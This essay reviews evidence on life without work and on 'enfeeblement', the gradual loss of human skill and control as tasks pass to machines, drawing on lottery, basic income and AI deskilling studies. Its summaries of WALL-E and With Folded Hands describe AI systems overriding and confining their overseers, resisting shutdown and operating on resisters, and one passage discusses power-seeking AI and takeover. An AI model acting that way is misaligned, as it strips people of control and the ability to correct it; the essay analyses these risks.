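Lottery winners come closest to having a free choice about work, since they got their money by chance. In the American and Swedish studies the review covers, between 85 and 89 per cent kept working after they won. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or reduced their hours. People who found their jobs rewarding were the most likely to stay.

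This doesn't prove that people would work if they had no need to. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000. At a 5 per cent return, that would provide less than $20,000 a year, which means many winners still needed a wage. Financial need is a weaker explanation for why the Americans in another study kept working, since they had won $5.2 million on average, though a few enormous prizes could account for that average.

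Sudden wealth doesn't seem to ruin people either. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared those who had by chance won different amounts. A prize of $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, a very small gain that showed no sign of fading. Any effect on happiness or mental health was smaller and may have been zero.

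In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied how people use the time that extra money frees up. They gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent.

People who received the money worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by about as much. Most of the freed time went to leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. People didn't find better jobs, though some of the younger ones may have studied more. They felt better in the first year, but by the second year they felt no better than the comparison group.

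The trial gives some reason to doubt that people with more spare time will take up poetry, caring or sport, but it isn't evidence that they would fall apart. An hour or two is a small change, and someone may sensibly want to rest after a tiring shift. People who expected the money to stop after three years also had good reason to keep their jobs. Chan and colleagues left out basic income trials because most participants still worked and needed to.

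### Living on someone else's money

Someone who lives on a spouse's income may not need a job, and again what they want matters more to how they fare than whether they work. In a study of mothers by Ciciolla, Curlee and Luthar, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, below even those who worked mainly for the money and would have preferred to be at home.

Depending on a spouse's income carries a risk that doesn't show while the marriage is happy. Women with their own income are more likely to leave a marriage, but only if they are unhappy in it. When couples divorce after 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and the man's by 21 per cent, largely because the woman has spent years out of paid work.

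Citizens of the Gulf states have depended on oil-funded governments. In 2001 most of these governments employed more than 60 per cent of working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. The jobs paid well, were secure and had lighter workloads than private ones. Across Arab countries, people in public jobs report being happier than people in private ones. Many young Gulf citizens have preferred to wait for a government post rather than take a private job.

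These jobs resemble those in the future that Saint-Paul imagined, in which companies pay people generously to sit in meetings. The evidence suggests that many people would happily accept such an arrangement. But it compares one kind of worker with another, so we can learn little from it about people with no job at all. Higher pay may also explain why public employees are happier.

The arrangement has also proved fragile. After oil prices collapsed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies and tried to move citizens into private work. According to the review, they often repressed people who objected. Citizens have few ways to influence a government that doesn't need their labour or their taxes.

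### If nobody were needed

Under full automation the three factors could all turn out well or badly, depending on what governments and communities did.

After full automation, nobody could choose to be an accountant whom clients needed. Nearly everyone would lose that option whether they liked it or not, as the unemployed do, but with a secure income they could choose how to spend their days, as retirees do. How the change came about would probably matter a great deal. If a hospital brought in robots only as its surgeons retired, nobody would lose a job. If it closed the department suddenly, the surgeons would be in the position of the Danish workers. Either way, young people who had wanted to be surgeons would lose the chance to become one.

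Choice also depends on being able to leave a bad arrangement. A divorced woman who has been out of work for 20 years can at least look for a job, but people living on payments from a government or the owners of machines would have no job to fall back on if the payments shrank. Imas saw this danger in a basic income.

A weekly choir rehearsal provides structure, company, activity and a shared purpose, as a job does, and people could still join a choir after full automation. Older people who volunteer tend to have a stronger sense of purpose and better health. Much of the difference appears at one hour a week, with little more beyond two, which fits the British findings about short jobs. Some of the difference may arise because healthy people are more likely to volunteer.

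Volunteers gain most when they feel appreciated, and appreciation could be harder to keep after full automation. People thank a volunteer who brings lunch to a housebound neighbour because the neighbour would otherwise go hungry. If a robot brings better food, the volunteer offers only company, though many would still be welcome for that. Status might be hardest to replace. The refugee men gained from feeling valuable to their families, and a father can't be valuable as an earner in a household that needs no earnings. He might not mind this if all other fathers were in the same position.

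**Social context.** The stigma of having no job ought to fade if almost nobody has one. In a British study, unemployment hurt people less when their partner, or many others in their region, were also out of work. The worst period could therefore come when a third of people have lost their jobs and the rest still judge them for not working. People who keep their jobs also tend to become less happy when those around them are losing theirs.

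But having neighbors who are also unemployed doesn't protect people by itself. In Marienthal, where only about one family in five had a member with regular work, people still sank into apathy. They were hungry and did not know when the factory might reopen. In the Danish study, losing a job raised the risk of death more where local unemployment was high.

Money would matter at least as much as attitudes. One comparison of factory closures found that they increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who have stronger safety nets. Chan and colleagues say that a universal basic income would fall well short because it replaces only the income from a job. Their evidence shows that income isn't enough, but in the Australian study it mattered more than any one of Jahoda's five other benefits of work, so income would still be the first thing to get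 right.

### Why the evidence may not carry over

All of these people lived in societies organized around work. Retirees are content partly because others think they have earned a rest, and someone who had never worked couldn't claim that. Nobody knows whether 30-year-olds without jobs after full automation would come to feel like today's retirees or like today's unemployed. People might stop thinking that rest has to be earned, just as nobody expects children to earn their playtime.

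Most of them could also believe that their society needed them, or people like them. A retired nurse knows that hospitals still depend on nurses and that younger colleagues may ask for advice. A lottery winner can go back to work next month. Even the unemployed weavers of Marienthal had a trade that had been useful and might be useful again. Under full automation, a nurse would know that no hospital would ever need a nurse again. Losing that belief might hurt a great deal, or people might get used to it within a generation, but nobody has yet been in a position to find out.

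The refugee experiment also lasted only eight weeks, and the American cash trial only three years. Retirees usually have the skills, friends and habits that a whole career gave them. None of the five groups grew up expecting never to be useful. Chan and colleagues suggest studying poor countries where many people have never had a regular job, and people who save enough to retire very young. Such studies would help a little.

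Finally, these people still did much for themselves. Most retirees cook, shop, drive, manage their money and look after grandchildren. Lottery winners decide what to do with their winnings, and a parent at home may work harder than a spouse in an office. In Marienthal the women, who had lost their wages but still had to cook and wash their children, walked faster than the men. Machines that could do every job could also do the housework and the paperwork. Evidence about people who have stopped earning a living is therefore a much weaker guide to how they would fare if they also stopped running their own lives.

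## The Wall-E scenario

The Wall-E scenario is a future in which machines meet every human need while people lose their abilities, their initiative and their say in how things are run. The people in Andrew Stanton's film *WALL-E* no longer earn a living or run their own lives. By 2805, rubbish and poison have made Earth uninhabitable. Seven centuries earlier, a giant company called Buy n Large moved humanity onto starships and left robots behind to clean up. It planned to bring everyone home within five years, but the clean-up failed.

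The passengers on one ship, the Axiom, are now so fat that they rarely leave their hovering chairs. Robots bring them meals in cups, and they talk to each other through screens even when their chairs are side by side. They seem content. According to a recorded message in the film, low gravity caused some of their bone loss, so laziness isn't the only cause of their condition.

Their captain, McCrea, has little to do because an autopilot called AUTO steers the ship. When a probe brings back a living plant, which shows that Earth can support life again, McCrea wants to go home. But in 2110 the head of Buy n Large had ordered the autopilots never to return, because Earth was too toxic, and AUTO still obeys. It tries to get rid of the plant and confines McCrea to his quarters. He tricks AUTO with a picture of the plant, gets up from his chair and switches the autopilot off by hand.

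AUTO is not superhuman. It can't reconsider an order when the facts change, and the ship's captain, who has barely stood up before, can fool it. A superintelligence would be much harder to trick or switch off, but it would be unlikely to overlook plants growing on Earth again. The film is therefore a better guide to what centuries of comfort might do to people than to how a superintelligence would treat them.

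The remedy in the film is subsistence work. Back on Earth, the captain shows the children how to plant the seedling and tells them they will grow vegetables and pizza. The passengers have an empty planet, no rent to pay, and robots to help them, advantages that people leaving a machine economy would lack. Even so, Stanton thought half the audience at a test screening expected them to die out, and the filmmakers added an animated sequence to the credits that shows them coping. The audience's doubt was reasonable, since nobody on board had ever grown anything.

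### Older versions of the idea

In H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine* (1895), the decline is hereditary. Its hero travels to the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small and gentle people who live among decaying palaces and have forgotten how to make fire. He guesses that humanity made life so safe that strength and intelligence stopped being useful and faded away. He later finds that this is only half the truth, because another human species, the Morlocks, tends machines underground and eats the Eloi. He supposes that the Morlocks kept more initiative because tending machinery always takes a little thought.

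The Axiom's passengers have had 700 years to decline, or about 28 generations of 25 years, while Wells allows about 32,000. Decline through evolution may take that sort of time, and it would also require weaker or less intelligent people to have more surviving children than others, which comfort alone doesn't guarantee. TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020), which discusses the fear under the name "Wall-E syndrome", also says that evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect the species to regress.

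Skills pass from parents to children by teaching, so they can be lost if a single generation doesn't teach them. A baby born on the Axiom could presumably still become an engineer if taught, but an Eloi baby might not be able to, because the Eloi's decline is inherited. Inherited decline would be the hardest kind to reverse, but it is also the slowest to happen.

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), the technology that looks after people also breaks down. Forster wrote the story in response to one of Wells's utopian novels, according to *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (Tearle, 2021). People live underground in identical rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, baths and music at the press of a button. When an airship passenger drops a book, he feels his arm muscles to see how they have failed him.

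The Machine decays slowly. The music develops gasping sighs, the bath water begins to stink and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People complain, a committee promises to forward the complaints, and after a while everybody gets used to the faults. The committee admits that the apparatus for mending things needs mending only when the beds stop arriving. The people who designed the Machine left full directions, but each of their successors learned only a portion, so nobody alive understands the whole. Humanity has also abolished the respirators that let people visit the surface, so the people inside can't escape. When the Machine stops, they die in the dark, and the only survivors are the few already living outside.

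Forster's Machine has no intelligence of its own. A superhuman AI could probably repair itself, so the danger of breakdown should shrink as machines improve.

In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), the danger comes from helpers who forbid effort. Small black robots arrive in a town and offer their services free, under a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They take over the police and the banks, then stop people from doing anything that might hurt them. They operate on the brains of those who resist, to make them happy. At the end the main character, Underhill, sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

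Unlike the Axiom's passengers, Underhill knows how to do things and wants to do them. His problem would get worse if the robots became more capable. Williamson later traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother kept him too long in a crib his father had built for his safety. He felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

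### What enfeeblement means

AI safety researchers call this kind of decline enfeeblement. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) say it can occur "if know-how erodes by delegating increasingly many important functions to machines". Humanity then loses the ability to govern itself and depends completely on machines, a scenario they compare to *WALL-E*.

"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" lists enfeeblement among eight speculative hazards that could contribute to an existential catastrophe, alongside AI weapons and AI that deceives people. The paper defines an existential risk as one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, and people could lose that potential while living in comfort.

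The explanation starts with competition rather than laziness. As the world speeds up, organisations may give control to AI to keep pace with others. People become economically irrelevant, find it hard to get back into industries that machines have taken over, and have few reasons to learn anything. For example, a hospital manager who would rather keep human doctors might still hand diagnosis to AI because a competing hospital already has.

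*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that people could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". The paper argues that the worst loss would be care, rather than knowledge or independence. By care it means the skills people use to find out what matters to them, commit to it and work on it together. On this view, people could know a great deal and vote on everything, and still be enfeebled if nothing mattered enough to them to use their knowledge or votes.

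### Five things people could lose

These accounts use one name for several losses, including the loss of physical condition, practical skill, understanding, initiative, and control over collective decisions. These are clearer when treated separately, since a person or a town could lose any one of them and keep most of the others.

Most people remember the humans in the film for their physical condition. Someone in poor condition spends the day between a bed and a chair and is out of breath after one flight of stairs. If many people are like this, the village football club closes because it can't find eleven who can run for 90 minutes. But machines that could cook and carry could also plan exercise, and TNW points out that AI might keep people healthy but subservient. People can also lose physical strength and keep control. Franklin Roosevelt couldn't walk unaided, and he led the United States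 for twelve years.

People could stay physically fit and still lack practical skills. A man who can run ten kilometres might be unable to make breakfast because a robot has always made it. Surgeons might approve each operation and watch a robot carry it out without ever having held a scalpel. If the robots stopped working, nobody at the hospital could take out an appendix.

Those surgeons might still understand appendicitis perfectly well, but other people might act without understanding. For example, a woman takes the pills her AI recommends, and they work, but she couldn't say what they are for. The staff at the water company can follow on-screen instructions to turn any valve, but can't explain why closing one of them cuts off the houses on the hill. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) warns that this kind of harm may appear as a profession or a public that is less and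 less able to see the reasons for decisions, rather than as a single bad decision.

Initiative means starting things without being prompted. A fit and well-informed person could still spend every day on an AI's good suggestions, such as a walk, a recipe or a friend to call, and go for months without making a plan of her own. A residents' association with a hall and money in the bank could repeat last year's programme because nobody proposes anything else. People without initiative can be very busy. Vashti, the main character in Forster's story, lectures and answers calls all day, but the one idea she passes on to her friends came from her son.

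The last loss is control over collective decisions. A woman who has avoided the other four losses writes to her councillor about a dangerous road and learns that the AI has already settled the matter. The council still meets every month, and each year it debates the AI's budget and passes it unchanged, because no councillor can work out the cost of an alternative without asking the AI. The judge who signs 40 machine-drafted judgments a day is in much the same position.

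The four stories combine these losses differently:

| | Body | Practical skill | Understanding | Initiative | Collective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WALL-E* | Very weak | Mostly lost | Mostly lost, though the captain learns fast | Dormant | AUTO overrules the captain |
| *The Time Machine* (Eloi) | Small and weak | Lost, even fire-making | Lost | Very little | None |
| *The Machine Stops* | Very weak | Mostly lost | Nobody understands the whole Machine | Rare | A committee has it in name |
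| *With Folded Hands* | Closely protected | Intact but forbidden | Intact | Strong, until surgery removes it | Lost almost at once |

Control probably matters most, because people who keep it can decide to recover their other abilities. The Axiom's passengers begin to do so only after the captain takes the helm.

### How delegation leads to more delegation

When people hand a task to a machine, they stop practising it. Without practice the task takes more effort, so they are more likely to hand it over next time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, describes enfeeblement as an accumulation of small choices that each make sense on their own. Past some threshold, the process reinforces itself.

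The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of this process in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

People may also lose confidence faster than they lose skill. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views of AI dependence, one participant admitted turning to chatbots too quickly despite knowing it would probably be better to work without them. Some participants felt lost without a chatbot, or like impostors. These self-reports don't show that anyone's ability had declined, but someone who wrongly believes a task has become too hard will still hand it over.

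An invented example illustrates how people could pass a point of no return. Suppose a man cooks his own meals until a friend lends him a robot cook. His skill starts at 1 and falls by a fifth in every year that he doesn't cook. The effort a meal takes him is

effort = 1/skill

and he will cook unaided only if the effort is below 1.5. Otherwise he orders food from some other machine.

| Years without cooking | Skill | Effort | Would he cook if the friend took the robot back? |
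|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.56 | No |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.95 | No |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.05 | No |

If the friend takes the robot back after one year, the man goes back to cooking and practice restores his skill. If the friend waits two years, the man won't start cooking again without help, and his skill keeps falling even though the robot that started the decline is gone.

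He would start cooking again if somebody cooked beside him and cut the effort by a third, to 1.04. If no other machine would feed him, he might put up with an effort of 3, and he would then have nearly five years in which he could still recover. Cooking one evening a month would delay the problem. If it halved his yearly loss to a tenth, he would still be willing to cook after three years, but not after four.

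In reality, not all skills fade like this. Someone who hasn't cycled for ten years can usually still ride a bicycle, and people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether reduced practice causes lasting loss, and for whom. There is better evidence of short-term effects. For example, in trials cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people solved fewer problems once researchers took away their AI assistant.

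A skill can also disappear between generations without anyone forgetting it. Suppose a hospital has 30 surgeons and one retires each year, while robots do all the operations that young doctors would have learned on. After 30 years no surgeons are left to teach new ones, even if each of them kept their skills until retirement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises the same worry about AI agents, whose users may never build the basic skills they would need to take over from the agents.

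Under full automation, though, machines would also be excellent teachers. The helper who cooks beside the man could be the robot. So humans could still learn a skill after its last human teacher retires, as long as the machines still work, people want lessons, and a superintelligence is willing to give them.

Organisations could also deliberately keep people in practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests giving people some tasks that a system would otherwise hand to machines, and accepting the minor inefficiencies. Without this practice, people might be able to delegate work but not to judge the result.

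The inefficiency may not stay minor. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, and a claim costs £1 if AI handles it and £40 if a person does. Keeping 5 per cent of the claims for people raises the bill from £100,000 to £295,000. A rival that kept none could charge less, and the relative gap would grow as AI became cheaper. Insurers would probably keep giving people this practice only if a law required all of them to, as an Amish church's rules bind all its members.

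### Poverty, conquest and apps

People now use the film's name for a wide range of complaints. Armon Dadgar, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, writes that people already live in a "WALL-E economy" of social media, food delivery and betting apps. These services do sell convenience, but some of his examples are companies that profit by harming their customers, such as a betting app that offers free credits to lure back a frequent gambler. The Wall-E scenario is different because people could decline even if the machines served them honestly and well.

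Poverty after losing a job is almost the reverse of the Wall-E scenario. The villagers of Marienthal were hungry, and money would have solved much of their problem. The Axiom's passengers already have everything they ask for, so money alone wouldn't help them. Dadgar objects that paying everyone a basic income from AI companies' profits would be like something from the film. That objection is weak as long as people would otherwise go hungry, but it shows that a policy against poverty needn't prevent enfeeblement.

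In a hostile takeover, by contrast, the AI seizes control against people's wishes to pursue its own aims. Hendrycks and Mazeika list power-seeking AI and enfeeblement as separate hazards. In the Wall-E scenario, people hand over control gradually, and the AI may not seek power. This could still lead to a takeover, because people who had forgotten how to run a power station or a government would struggle to resist an AI that turned against them, or a person who had gained control of it.

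### Whether dependence is only specialisation

People in cities already depend completely on farms and power grids that they couldn't run themselves, yet hardly anyone calls them enfeebled. Handing those jobs to specialists has made them richer and given them more time for things they do well. Handing the remaining jobs to machines may not enfeeble people either.

One answer is that when people specialise, somebody still has each skill. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 50 trades, with 20 people in each. Each person knows one trade, and the town can do all 50. Then machines take over every trade, and everyone keeps up just one, gardening, as a hobby. Each person can still do one trade and depends on others for the rest, as before, but the town can now do only one.

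Specialists also need each other. A dentist depends on farmers for food, and farmers depend on the dentist when they have a toothache, so each can refuse bad terms from the other. An AI that did everything might need nothing from the townspeople, who would then have no work to withhold if they disliked how it or its owners treated them.

Nobody today understands everything that goes into running a country's economy, so Forster is too strict in treating the lack of anyone who understands the whole system as a sign of decline. It matters more that people who know different parts can combine their knowledge when something goes wrong. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* sets a similar standard by comparing AI with democracy. Citizens delegate lawmaking to representatives, but remain in charge only while they can still understand, criticise and replace them. With AI, not everyone has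 to be an expert, but some people must be able to build the systems and others to interpret them, those affected must be able to challenge them, and institutions must be able to revise them.

The comparison with specialisation holds for many individual skills. Few people can shoe a horse or write shorthand, and the world is not governed any worse as a result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts delegation as harmless when the helper is reliable and people need the lost skill only in limited contexts. By that test, the man with the robot cook has lost little if he can always get a meal. TNW similarly calls internet search a tool like fire, not a crutch. Fire is a less reassuring example, though, because Wells's Eloi had forgotten how to make it.

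Losing one skill can also leave more time for a better one. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) expresses the hope that people who hand over technical tasks could develop their judgment and character instead. That would be a good exchange, roughly like an engineer becoming a manager. But under full automation machines could do the manager's work as well, so people would have to choose to keep making the judgments themselves. A town council could let AI lay every water pipe and still debate which streets should get them first. If it also asked the AI to decide that, and adopted the answer every time, the councillors would no longer be developing their judgment.

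## Evidence that people lose skills they hand to machines

Nobody can yet test whether a whole society would lose its judgment to machines, but researchers have tested whether individuals lose particular skills. They usually let people work with AI for a while, take it away, and compare their work with that of people who never had it, or with their own earlier work.

People can do badly in such a test for different reasons. Some have lost a skill they once had, which is called deskilling. Others never learned it, because the AI did the work they would have learned from. Others still have the skill but no longer try as hard. They may only need a reason to try harder, while people who never learned the skill need teaching.

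### Experienced doctors

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure.

Four Polish centres began using AI in colonoscopy at the end of 2021, but only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

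Something other than the AI may have caused part of the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as they would if chance had raised the earlier figures. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before it arrived, though chance could explain that difference. Either the doctors' loss of skill cancelled out the AI's help, or different patients and busier clinics lowered detection both with and without the AI.

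The doctors also still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, about 11 a month each. People with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget how to spot a growth while practising that often. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the Polish result is at least partly due to reduced effort, and the doctors might recover quickly.

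A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before using AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results after using AI were no better or worse than before. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

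The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The newer Norwegian doctors also had about 17 months between the first and last phases to improve through ordinary experience, which could have hidden a loss. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

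*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one, so the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is thin.

### Programmers and school pupils

There is better evidence that people who use AI while learning a skill may not learn it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

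The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 per cent. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to do it.

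How people used the AI seemed to affect how much they learned. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people who ask questions may learn more anyway. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered later.

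Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, ran a larger trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute classes, a teacher reviewed a topic in mathematics, the pupils solved practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems with no help. The researchers assigned whole classrooms at random to one of three groups:

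| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 per cent | 32 per cent |
| A plain chatbot based on GPT-4 | 42 per cent | 27 per cent |
| A tutoring version that gave hints and withheld answers | 65 per cent | 32 per cent |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. Pupils most often just asked it for the answer. It was right only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the lower exam scores. Pupils did no worse on exam problems where the chatbot had often reasoned wrongly on the matching practice problem. More likely, copying took the place of practice. Practice scores also counted towards the pupils' grades, which gave them a reason to copy.

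The tutoring version avoided this harm, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those with a textbook. They thought they had done better, and pupils with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had done worse. A school that relied on practice marks or pupils' own impressions would therefore have concluded that both chatbots were working.

These trials lasted hours or weeks. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses records from 2018 to 2025 of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for contests and are free to use AI. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. The researchers found no such link among people on the teams for two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI select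 people who use it to practise more effectively and exclude those who let it practise for them. Because the researchers only observed these users, they can't rule out that people who were improving slowly anyway turned to AI more.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied effort as well as ability in three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, some had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving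 up.

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in that experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26 per cent of the people working alone but only 3 per cent of the AI group. The group working alone therefore lost more of its weakest members and looked better than it should have.

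In the second experiment, 667 people took a short test before anyone had AI, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to drop. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment: people who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the problems, and those who had not solved 77 per cent. The AI users also skipped more problems, 10 per cent against 7, but that difference could be chance. In the third experiment, 201 people answered questions about short texts. Those who had used AI got 76 per cent right and skipped 8 per cent, while the others got 89 per cent right and skipped 1 per cent.

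People solve fewer problems immediately after losing access to AI, but the evidence that they give up sooner is weaker. Both effects were strongest among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as those who had worked alone.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so that working alone feels harder. That would make people who delegate more likely to delegate again. The effect could also wear off quickly. The researchers tested people only once, right after removing the AI, and say they don't know whether it lasts even a few hours.

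*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. If the same holds elsewhere, the problem should grow as AI gets cheaper.

### When AI helps people learn

Other trials have found that AI can teach people well. *Teaching with Gemini* describes one in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. In half the classrooms, teachers used a guided-learning version of Google's Gemini in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Their pupils' scores rose 0.26 standard deviations more than the other pupils' scores, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

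Google DeepMind (2026), which makes Gemini, calls this 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is so large partly because pupils there usually progress slowly, by an implied 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations or so a year. The same gain elsewhere might amount to much less extra schooling.

The plain chatbot that Bastani and colleagues tested in Turkey instead lowered exam scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 42nd from the bottom.

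Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found evidence against the idea that students learn only if something forces them to think first. They gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor to help them prepare for an exam that rewarded good results. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read on their own first.

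The students' motives may explain more. Fischer's students had a reason to understand the material, since they were rewarded only for the exam. The Turkish pupils earned marks for practice answers as well as for the exam, and nothing depended on whether Liu's participants could do fractions. In Sierra Leone, a teacher in the room guided pupils as they worked in pairs. But no trial has varied the motive while keeping the tutor the same, so this is only a guess.

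The design of the tutor probably matters as well. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that the value of AI help with mathematics practice depended on structuring it so that students learned from their mistakes. Even then, the gains on a later test were close to what chance could produce. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people who got feedback about their own thinking left less of it to AI assistants.

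### Keeping a skill by rule

Airline pilots have worked with autopilots for decades and can still fly without them. Bastani and colleagues mention that over-reliance on autopilots led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use them less. American law also bars airline pilots from flying a type of aircraft unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in it, or in an approved simulator, in the previous 90 days.

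This shows that a large profession can keep up a skill after machines have taken over much of the work. It is weaker evidence about how much practice is needed, because no regulator would let half its pilots stop practising for comparison. Flying also has advantages that other jobs lack. Every airline must follow the rules, so none can save money by dropping the practice, and pilots can rehearse an engine failure in a simulator without endangering anyone.

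The Decoder reports that experts responded to the Polish study by calling for regular practice without AI. Doctors would usually do this practice on patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if doctors did 200 of every 1,000 colonoscopies unaided, about 16 patients would be left with adenomas that a doctor using AI would have found, and those patients might reasonably object. If AI adds nothing for experienced doctors, as the Norwegian trial suggests, patients would lose nothing from the practice, but those doctors would also have little reason to use AI.

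The Polish doctors got at least that much practice, and their results still fell. So requiring people to do some work unaided may not be enough if they treat it as routine. Pilots in a simulator know that an examiner is watching and that they can fail. A hospital could similarly test doctors, at no risk to patients, on recorded colonoscopies in which it already knows where the growths are.

Rules that make people practise without AI are also hard to enforce when people work alone. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In their second, about 25 per cent did so despite an explicit warning. Recording everyone's screen solved the problem, but few workers would welcome that every day.

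### How far the findings reach

The studies cover short periods:

| Study | People | Time with AI | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors | About 3 months | Keeping a skill |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | 69 to 312 colonoscopies each | Keeping and improving a skill |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Part of four 90-minute classes | Learning a skill |
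| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Up to 35 minutes | Learning a skill |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 adults | Less than 15 minutes | Solving problems and persisting |

None of these studies shows that people are becoming less capable in general. A doctor who misses more growths may be as good as ever at talking to patients, and a programmer who doesn't learn Trio may spend the time learning something else. They also can't show decline from one generation to the next, because they followed the same people over a short time. The Codeforces records cover seven years, but they measure only one skill among people who chose to practise it.

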